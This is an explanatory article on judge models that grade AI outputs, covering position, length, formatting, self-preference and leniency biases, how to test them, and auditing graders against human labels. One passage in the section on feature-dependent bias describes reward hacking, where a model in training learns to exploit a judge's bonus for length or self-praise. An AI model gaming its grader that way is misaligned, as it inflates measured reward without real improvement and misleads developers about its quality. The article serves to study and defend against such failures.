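# Bias in judge models, and how to version and audit automated graders in production AI systems

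## What judge models are and where their scores are used

A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or compares outputs, usually those of another AI system. Developers use one when no simple program can grade the outputs. A script can check whether the answer to a calculation is 42, but not whether a reply to an angry customer has the right tone. People can judge tone, but having them read every output of a busy product would be too slow and expensive.

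A judge model receives a question, an answer and a rubric (the written scoring criteria) as text and returns a number, often with a few sentences of explanation. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a small example. The question is where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft during the Second World War, and the rubric runs from 1 for an answer that is completely off topic to 10 for one that shows deep understanding. "The areas with the least bullet holes" earns about a 3 because it leaves out the reasoning. An answer earns a 9 or 10 if it explains that aircraft hit in those places seldom came back, so the survivors showed no damage there.

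Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, a leading model of the time, compare chatbots' answers, and found that its verdicts matched human ones more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They also described judges that favoured the first answer or the longer one. LLM judges were adopted before these biases were fixed, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in production.

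### One answer or two, and the rest of the grader

A judge can score a single answer, as in the aircraft example, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. The developer can also give the judge a reference answer to mark against in either case. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Comparison also doesn't show how good an answer is, since the better of two bad answers still wins. Single scoring needs only one judgment per answer, and a team can check the scores against a pass mark. However, Zheng and colleagues expected in 2023 that single scores would likely change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

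The judge model is only one part of the grader, the whole system that turns an output into a score. OpenAI's developer guide, *Graders*, sets out the parts in a single configuration: the exact model version, the prompt with its rubric, the permitted range of scores, the sampling settings and the pass threshold. A formula can also combine several graders' results, for instance by averaging a check on a name with a check on an email address. Any reply that is not a number counts as 0, so if a judge began to answer "eight" instead of 8, a good answer would score 0 even though the judge's assessment had not changed. OpenAI is retiring this tool, but any grader built on a judge model has these parts in some form.

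Many graders also combine a judge model with ordinary code. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which an AI agent handles a refund. A judge model decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly, and code checks that the refund went through.

### Where the scores go

In training, the score can be the reward signal, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with a rubric. The model under training writes an answer, a judge scores it against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This lets developers apply reinforcement learning to creative writing or health advice, where a program can't verify the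 result as it can in mathematics or code.

Scores can also gate releases, so that a change ships only if its scores pass a set test. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate near 100 percent, and treating any drop as a sign that something broke. After release, teams often use the same kind of judge for live monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: a judge scores the product's interactions, a dashboard tracks the rolling average, and the on-call team gets a page when the average drops.

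Benchmarks use judge models' scores to rank models. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, the test set Zheng and colleagues introduced, and then judge all five models' answers.

Some judge models score people's work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judge models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of the twelve also marked 1,400 student essays in English. This audit did not affect any student's results, but in a working system such marks can determine which course a student is placed in or whether they fail.

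### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum, and the same sum serves for all these uses:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is the score the answer deserves. Noise is the part of the score that varies when the same judge scores the same answer again. Much of it arises because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier repeat tests in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Bias is a systematic error, which stays the same however many times the judge scores the answer.

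A judge might score an answer four times and give it 8, 7, 9 and 8 when it deserves a 6. The average is 8, because the noise in the four calls (0, −1, +1 and 0) cancels out but the bias of +2 remains. With n calls, the typical size of the remaining noise is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging a hundred calls would make it ten times smaller than in a single call, but the average would still be close to 8 instead of 6.

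Judge models can score consistently and still be inaccurate or biased. Sunkavalli scored each essay at least three times with each judge and found that one or two calls were enough to get a score the judge would repeat. However, the averaged scores were less accurate than a second trained human's on three of the four English essay sets. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a strong bias towards answers in one position. The two are compatible, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

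Having copies of one judge vote does not solve the problem either, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the accuracy of such juries with predictions that assumed independent errors. The predictions were off by a median of 0.078 on one test set and 0.093 on another. Allowing for shared errors reduced these gaps to 0.008 and 0.004.

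Using different judges helps more. Zhu and colleagues split the variance of a benchmark score into four parts: differences between questions, randomness in the answers, leftover noise, and differences between judges. Adding questions shrinks every part except the last, which shrinks only with more judges. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of their five models, averaging over 80 questions cuts the first three parts from a total of 3.28 to 0.04, but the judge part stays at 0.95. With one judge, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about that model's score therefore comes from the choice of judge. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that even a full panel's scores can't separate quality from an error that all the judges share.

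### Constant and feature-dependent bias

How much harm a bias does depends on its shape. The simplest shape is a constant offset, where a judge marks everything two points too low. The alternative is a bias tied to some feature of the answer, such as its length. Here are three invented answers on a ten-point scale with a pass mark of 6:

| Answer | True quality | Judge with a constant offset of −2 | Judge that adds 2 for length |
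|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| B (long) | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| C (long) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A and B pass on true quality, and C fails. The severe judge fails all three but preserves their order and the gaps between their scores, because its offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The judge that rewards length passes all three and ranks B above A.

So a constant offset matters wherever someone compares a score with a fixed cut-off. On Sunkavalli's essays, the judges' severity, meaning how far below the human reference each one marked, spanned 219 points on ENEM's 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human marks still all lay between .47 and .56, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change a correlation. A school that chose its judge by correlation alone could pick a harsh or lenient one without noticing, and in the worst case the share of false fails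 at a cut-off reached 56 percent. Severity affected rankings much less. Sunkavalli also ranked the judges by their agreement with human marks, tested whether adjusting for severity would change their order, and found no reversal larger than chance could produce.

Whether a judge's offset matters to a release gate depends on the gate's rule. If the gate requires an average score of at least 8, the offset affects what ships. If it requires the new version to beat the old one, and the same grader scores both, the offset cancels out. Pass/fail verdicts need more care, because a judge's error rate depends on whether the answer was right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. A system that is right half the time would then get a pass rate of 60 percent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3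 × 0.5), and one that is right 90 percent of the time would get 84 percent, so a true gain of 40 points would be measured as 24.

A steady offset in the judge's scores is harmless in live monitoring, because the team watches the trend. But if the judge becomes half a point harsher overnight, the scores on the dashboard drop by half a point, just as they would if the product had got worse.

Feature-dependent bias does the most harm in training. A bonus for length or self-praise changes which of several answers to a prompt scores highest, and the training algorithm will reinforce whatever earns the bonus. This is one way reward hacking happens, where the measured reward rises without any improvement in the task. Adding the same number to every reward does not cause this problem, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

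The same kind of bias affects benchmarks, and in the scores that Zhu and colleagues collected, judges differed by more than a constant offset. A constant offset would leave the gap between any two models the same under every judge. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B was 2.69 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, 0.59 with Llama 3.3 70B, and zero with Qwen itself. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. On MindEval, a narrower test of mental-health conversations, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, so the severity of the problem varies between benchmarks.

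Even a constant offset in a judge's scores can distort a ranking if it pushes them to the end of the scale. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash gave three of the five models averages of 9.88, 9.71 and 9.62 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

Dubois and colleagues separate the two kinds of bias with a statistical model of scores. One term for each grader captures general severity, and another for each combination of grader and graded model captures favouritism. In their simulated data, the automated grader gives lower scores than the human expert, but both put the same model ahead. On similar simulated data, a standard agreement statistic came out below zero, suggesting that the graders disagreed about nearly everything. Removing each grader's constant offset raised the statistic substantially. Low agreement alone therefore does not show whether a judge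 is erratic or merely strict.

### Fixed points for comparison

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so in practice evaluators use human labels (scores or verdicts given by people) instead. People also make mistakes and disagree, so any bias measured against their labels is relative to those people.

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge re-scores from time to time. In Li's version, the team sets the items aside before monitoring begins and never changes them or their labels, so product changes cannot affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

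A grader's judge model may change because of how providers name their models. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model behind one alias, `chat-latest`, on 24 June and 6 August 2026. A grader that calls `chat-latest` can therefore get a new judge without anyone on the team editing the grader.

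A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, but changes to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

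## Testing a judge for bias

Since nobody can observe an answer's true quality, testers look for bias by changing one feature that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, while keeping everything else the same. If the verdicts shift across many pairs, that feature is responsible. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye et al., 2025) presents CALM, a framework that automatically edits answers to test for twelve kinds of bias.

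*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on 375 pairs of answers. An unbiased judge should declare a tie on 350 of them. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature being tested, such as greater length, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10, and declares 10 ties, its length score is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. A score of 0 means the judge leans neither way overall, and +1 or −1 means it always leans the same way.

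The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have since superseded all five. Their scores still show how much judges can differ, but a team choosing a judge today needs to rerun the tests.

### Answer order

The simplest test for position bias is to put the same answer in both slots. Because the answers are identical, any preference comes from position. None of Soumik's five judges scored above 0.04 on this test.

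A judge that correctly calls two identical texts a tie may still be biased, because that tie is easy to spot. A harder test has the judge compare two different answers twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes with the order. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of wins that go to whichever answer is shown first.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, and in 20 of them it picks a different answer when the order is swapped. If it picks the first slot both times in all 20, the first slot wins 120 of the 200 verdicts and the position bias is 0.10. If it picks the first slot both times in ten of them and the second slot both times in the other ten, the position bias is zero. A tester who reports only the position bias would then miss that the order still decides a fifth of the pairs.

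Norman and colleagues ran the harder test on 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done well on Soumik's test with identical answers, came second to last with 0.125. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that passing the easy test is weak evidence of passing the hard one. Frontier models generally did better than small ones, though GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and the results could differ with it on.

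Flips were also more common on harder material. Among the 16 judges tested on both benchmarks, the median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 0.08 to 0.25, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. A team therefore needs to run this test on its own kind of task.

The usual remedy is for the production grader to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and declare a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik tested this on two benchmarks and got opposite results. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, swapping raised every judge's agreement with human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, although only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. On 200 comparisons from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, swapping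 lowered every judge's agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

Ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so only 3 or 4 percent of the time, so many of the extra ties were correct. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong. For tasks like that, a team could send disagreements to another judge or a person instead of counting them as ties. A grader that scores one answer at a time doesn't have this problem, since there is no order to swap.

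### Length

The test for length bias, also called verbosity bias, keeps the content the same and varies the number of words. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. In 16 of the pairs, the model's version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by the real word counts.

Longer answers often do contain more, so a judge that picks them isn't necessarily biased. Soumik therefore added 25 control pairs, each with a full answer and a copy cut to about 40 percent of its length. A judge that ignores padding but values completeness should score near zero on the expanded pairs and pick the full answer in the control pairs. All five judges passed the control, with at least 88 percent correct. On the padded answers they split. The table also gives their scores with a longer prompt, and their scores for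 formatting:

| Judge | Lean towards padding, simple prompt | Lean towards padding, longer prompt | Lean towards formatting, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With the simple prompt, three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's margin was six pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. The 28-pair gap between Claude and Llama is too wide to be due to chance. No single correction would suit all these judges, because a penalty on long answers would offset Llama's bias but push Claude further towards short ones.

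Length bias also depends on the prompt. Soumik combined the longer prompt in the table, which required rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, with order swapping. Under this setup, both GPT-4o and Claude began to favour padding. Yet the same setup gave Claude its best agreement with people on MT-Bench, up from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5 to 71.0 percent, the highest in the study. A prompt change can therefore make a grader more accurate overall but more biased towards length. None of Soumik's nine strategies reduced length bias across all the models.

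Norman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by correlating the difference in length between unmodified MT-Bench answers with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B (0.001) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.003), the two that favoured padding most in Soumik's test. But natural answers differ in many ways besides length, and a near-zero correlation could hide a preference for padding that something else cancels out. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising from their single prompt and measure. The controlled pairs test more directly whether padding improves an answer's chance of winning.

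### Formatting and rubrics

To test for style bias, Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of the 50 pairs appeared in both orders, so position could not affect the result. Style bias was the largest bias in the study. Four of the five judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored near zero.

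Formatted answers may be easier to read. To check this, Soumik and one other person chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while the four judges picked it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. The human figure is rough because there were only two annotators, and they agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs. Still, the results suggest that the choice is close for people and one-sided for most of the judges.

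The bias also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). A test on one kind of content can therefore miss the bias or exaggerate it.

Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before the judge sees them, but did not test this. Conversion should work where formatting is irrelevant, but not where the user asked for a table or a list. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped somewhat, cutting the style score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

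Using a rubric to stop a judge from rewarding appearance had weak results in Soumik's tests. The rubric had five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Adding it changed agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, all within the range of chance. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's agreement by 8 points.

One possible reason is that the judge gave its overall verdict separately from its scores on the five criteria, so nothing forced the two to match. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measures how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on individual criteria, and reports that many widely used judges do not faithfully apply the scheme in their instructions. A team can prevent this mismatch by asking the judge only for the individual scores and combining them in ordinary code.

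### The judge's own answers

Self-preference is harder to test because a judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or that answer may be better. In Soumik's test, different models independently wrote the answers in each pair, so the answers could differ in quality as well as origin.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality fixed. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. The measure is:

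self-preference = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (share of pairs between other models in which it picks an arbitrarily chosen target both times)

For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, this gives 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the strongest self-preference in the study. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gives 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so Claude favoured other models' answers over its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no reliable preference either way. Models that wrote better answers were not fairer judges.

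The researchers also checked whether each model could judge accurately, using 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no self-preference (−0.001), but it picked the better answer only 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, and its choices nearly always changed with the order of the answers. A low bias score means little without a check like this. Of the 13 models that got at least 80 percent right, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were roughly neutral.

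The formula may not fully isolate self-preference. Subtracting the second share corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order and so rarely pick anything twice, but it doesn't seem to remove all general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Because the target is arbitrary, even a judge with a strong preference for bullet points would pick the target only about half the time. If that judge also writes in bullet points, it will pick its own answers more often than that, without recognising them as its own. The distinction may not matter much to someone running a grader, since the scores favour that model either way, but it does affect the remedy. Removing the bullet points would correct for the style preference but not for a judge recognising its own answers.

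The notion of equal quality also depends on two judge models, which may have biases of their own. On deliberately difficult cases, the models' groupings agreed with those of three human experts on 79.8 percent of pairs.

An obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models it scores, but relationships between models can be hard to see. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which a model trains on text that another model wrote and picks up its style. If that other model, or one related to it, later serves as the judge, it tends to reward that style. Outsiders often can't rule this out because most developers don't publish their training sources. A team can at least test the judge on its own outputs and those of models known to be related to it.

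Models from the same family can differ in how much they favour their own answers. In Yang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3-0324 was close to neutral (0.024), while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favoured its own answers (0.226). When a benchmark covers models from every major developer, there may be no unrelated judge available.

Yang and colleagues tested another remedy on four models with high self-preference. Each model had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the verdict. This lowered self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9 percent, so the average drop for the other three must have been less than 20 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which had reduced style bias in Soumik's test, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

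### Known-bad answers

These tests all concern which answers a judge favours, but a judge may also approve nearly everything. To test for this agreeableness bias, a team keeps the task and prompt fixed and gives the judge a mix of outputs that people have already marked as valid or invalid. The team then measures the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts and the share of invalid ones that it rejects.

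Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judge models against human labels in *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore. Six language models had written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts had labelled each comment as valid or invalid. Some of the invalid comments suggested a wrong fix, and others referred to code that the student had not written. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8 percent.

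Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid. On 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, a judge that accepts 96 percent of the valid ones and rejects 25 percent of the invalid ones would classify 888 valid and 19 invalid comments correctly. Its accuracy would be 91 percent, slightly below the 92.5 percent it would get by accepting every comment.

A test for agreeableness thus needs enough bad examples to estimate the catch rate properly. With only 20, each one moves the rate by five points. A team whose product seldom fails may have to collect failures over time or plant errors in good outputs. Planted errors take little effort to make, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. The finding comes from one task, and Jain and colleagues leave open whether it holds in other domains.

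### Panels and shared errors

Combining the verdicts of several judges can reduce bias, and it helps more when the judges' biases point in different directions. Averaging the simple-prompt scores of Soumik's five judges gives a length bias of +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44, because the judges' biases partly offset one another. The average style bias is +0.53, because all five judges are biased in the same direction. A panel also dilutes self-preference if its judges come from different model families and most are unrelated to the model that wrote the answer.

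Judges tend to share a bias toward agreeableness, and Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote did little to correct it. A panel of all 14 judges, with eight votes needed to accept a comment, caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid ones. Letting any four judges veto a comment caught 30.9 percent of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid ones.

A short calculation shows two separate problems. Suppose that each of the 14 judges caught 25 percent of the bad comments and that their errors were independent. At least seven would then flag a given bad comment only about 4 percent of the time, so a majority vote would do much worse than a single judge. The first problem is that voting amplifies what most judges tend to do, which here is approve. The four-vote veto would catch about 48 percent of the bad comments under the same assumptions. The real veto caught far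 fewer because of the second problem, which is that the judges tended to miss the same comments. Adding judges helps little when that happens.

About 9.7 percent of the judges' replies were also missing or in the wrong format. With those gaps, the majority vote's estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the replies reduced the largest error to 4.8 points, so some of the panel's apparent bias came from a failure in the code that read its replies. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but a panel still needs labelled examples, because Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the right number of votes for a veto. They reduced the error further, to 1.2 points, by using such labels to estimate and correct for each judge's error rates.

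### Separating several biases at once

The controlled tests change one feature at a time, but real outputs differ in several ways at once. If models from the judge's family also write longer answers, a preference for their answers could be due to family, length or both. A regression can estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

In an invented example, a judge compares 400 pairs of answers, each with one from model A, which belongs to the judge's own family, and one from model B. Human graders rate the two models equally good, whether A's answer or B's is longer.

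| | Pairs | Judge picks A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 300 | 240 (80 percent) | 4 to 1 |
| A's answer is shorter | 100 | 50 (50 percent) | 1 to 1 |

Overall, the judge picks A in 290 of the 400 pairs, or 72.5 percent. The table shows what we would expect if belonging to the judge's family doubled A's odds, being longer doubled them again, and being shorter halved them. That gives odds of 2 × 2 = 4 in the first row and 2 × ½ = 1 in the second. With answers of equal length, the judge would pick A by 2 to 1, or 67 percent of the time. A tester who looked only at the 72.5 percent total would attribute all of the preference to family.

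A logistic regression finds these multipliers from the data. It works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition:

log-odds that A wins = 0.69 + 0.69 × L

L is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The first 0.69 is the family effect and the second is the length effect. Both are the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. More terms can cover position, formatting or the question's subject.

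The method of Dubois and colleagues follows the same logic in more detail. They account for the actual difference in length and estimate its effect separately for each grader, including a human one. The tester can then see whether people also favour longer answers, and doesn't mistake a shared preference for a fault in the judge. For scores from 1 to 10, they assume an underlying continuous scale and estimate the cut-off points between scores, because the step from 9 to 10 may not mean the same as the step from 5 to 6. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. In their example of self-preference, the ranges partly overlapped, and they concluded that a firm answer would need more data.

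A regression can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If A's answers had been longer in all 400 pairs, no calculation could have separated the judge's preference for family from its preference for length. The tester would have had to add pairs in which A's answer was shorter or the same length. Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their examples show how to do the analysis but give no evidence about real judges.

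### Google's audit method

Lagonsin reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026) that Google set out a three-part method for auditing judge models in October 2026. In the first part, the team checks stability by having the judge score the same output several times and calculating how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. This check detects noise, but a consistently biased judge such as Qwen 3 8B can easily pass it.

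In the second part, the team compares the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Google's reason for this is that when most test items are valid, a lenient judge looks accurate while missing the errors, as the Python feedback illustrates.

The third part uses several judges in two ways. Separate judges each score a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished formatting is less likely to raise the accuracy score. At least two different models also score the same output, and the team treats a growing gap between their scores as a warning that one may have deteriorated. This comparison doesn't require immediate human review, but it misses biases the models share, such as the formatting bias that most of Soumik's judges had.

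As Lagonsin describes them, none of the three parts changes an answer's order, length or format while keeping its content fixed. Norman and colleagues' own minimum protocol includes order swapping, at least three repeat runs, and tests on two different kinds of benchmark. A team following Google's method would need to add the other controlled tests itself. These are cheap to run. Soumik has published the 375 pairs, and judging all of them would cost about 40 cents at the Gemini 2.5 Flash rate in that study, roughly $0.001 per comparison.

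## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its scores

Controlled tests can show that a judge favours padding or bullet points, but they don't measure how far its scores are from the right ones on a product's everyday outputs. To measure this error, a team has people score a sample of those outputs and compares their scores with the judge's. The team can then use the same sample to correct the judge's results, for instance when the judge passes too many bad answers.

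### Drawing and labelling the sample

The simplest sample is a random draw from the outputs that the judge scores in production. If most outputs are easy to judge, this sample will contain few of the hard and borderline cases where judges go wrong. The team can add more of these, such as outputs close to the pass mark or outputs on which two judges disagree, as long as it records how heavily it oversampled them.

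Suppose a product has generated 9,000 clear outputs and 1,000 borderline ones, and people label 100 of each. The judge agrees with the human labels on 98 of the clear outputs and 70 of the borderline ones, or 84 percent of the sample. But borderline cases make up half the sample and only a tenth of production. Weighting each group by its share of production gives an estimated agreement rate of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 percent.

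At least two people should label each output, working separately and without seeing the judge's score. The team can then compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often the people agree with each other. If the judge matches one person's labels 75 percent of the time, that is a good result when a second person matches them 76 percent of the time, but a poor one when the second person matches them 95 percent of the time. If the people often disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous, and the team should fix that before evaluating the judge.

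### Agreement statistics

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It suits numerical scores but can't detect a judge's severity.

For verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the person give the same verdict. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

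κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human labeler would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The lenient judge of Python feedback from the previous section shows the difference. Out of 1,000 comments, it accepted 888 of the 925 valid ones and 56 of the 75 invalid ones, so it agreed with the experts 90.7 percent of the time. The experts accepted 92.5 percent of the comments and the judge accepted 94.4 percent. By chance, both would accept a comment 87.3 percent of the time (0.925 × 0.944) and both would reject it 0.4 percent of the time, so they would agree 87.7 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.907 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or about 0.24.

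Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, and it changes with the share of outputs that are good, even when the judge behaves the same way. A judge that accepts 95 percent of good outputs and rejects 70 percent of bad ones has a kappa of 0.65 if half the outputs are good and 0.50 if 95 percent are.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The Python judge had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 25 percent, which shows that it was lenient. These rates don't depend on what share of the outputs are good, but they do depend on how hard the good and bad outputs are to tell apart. If the judge gives numerical scores, calculating the rates also requires a pass mark, and an answer that misses it by one point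 then counts the same as one that misses it by five.

Published agreement figures need careful reading. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 79 to 85 percent for their 21 judges, but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

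The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, people called 24 percent of pairs a tie, while most judges called only 3 or 4 percent a tie. If such a judge agreed with people on 85 percent of the pairs that people didn't call a tie, it would agree with them on about 65 percent of all pairs and have a kappa of about 0.44, in the middle of the range that Norman and colleagues report. Teams should check which items a published figure covers before relying on it.

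Good agreement on one task is also weak evidence of good agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness.

### An audit of essay marking

Sunkavalli compared twelve judge models from four providers with human marks on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The model calls cost about $460 in total.

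On the 1,000-point scale of the Brazilian exam, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference on average. The other eleven judges marked below the reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. This 219-point spread, reported earlier, does not show up in the correlations of .47 to .56.

Two trained people had marked each of the English essays, so the spread among judges can be compared with the spread among humans. The two people's averages differed by about 1 percent of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. The widest gap among eleven judges will usually exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair.

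The second human mark also gives a comparison for the judges' correlations. Across the four sets of English essays, the best judge's correlation with one of the human markers ranged from .51 to .69, against .62 to .77 for the other human marker. On one set, the judge's correlation was higher. The Portuguese essays have only one published set of marks each, from websites where students submit practice essays, so it is impossible to tell how much of the modest agreement there comes from the judges and how much from inconsistent human marking.

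A judge's severity also changes with the task and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest marker in Portuguese but ranked sixth of eleven in English, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (.56). A team therefore can't correct its own scores by subtracting a severity figure from someone else's audit.

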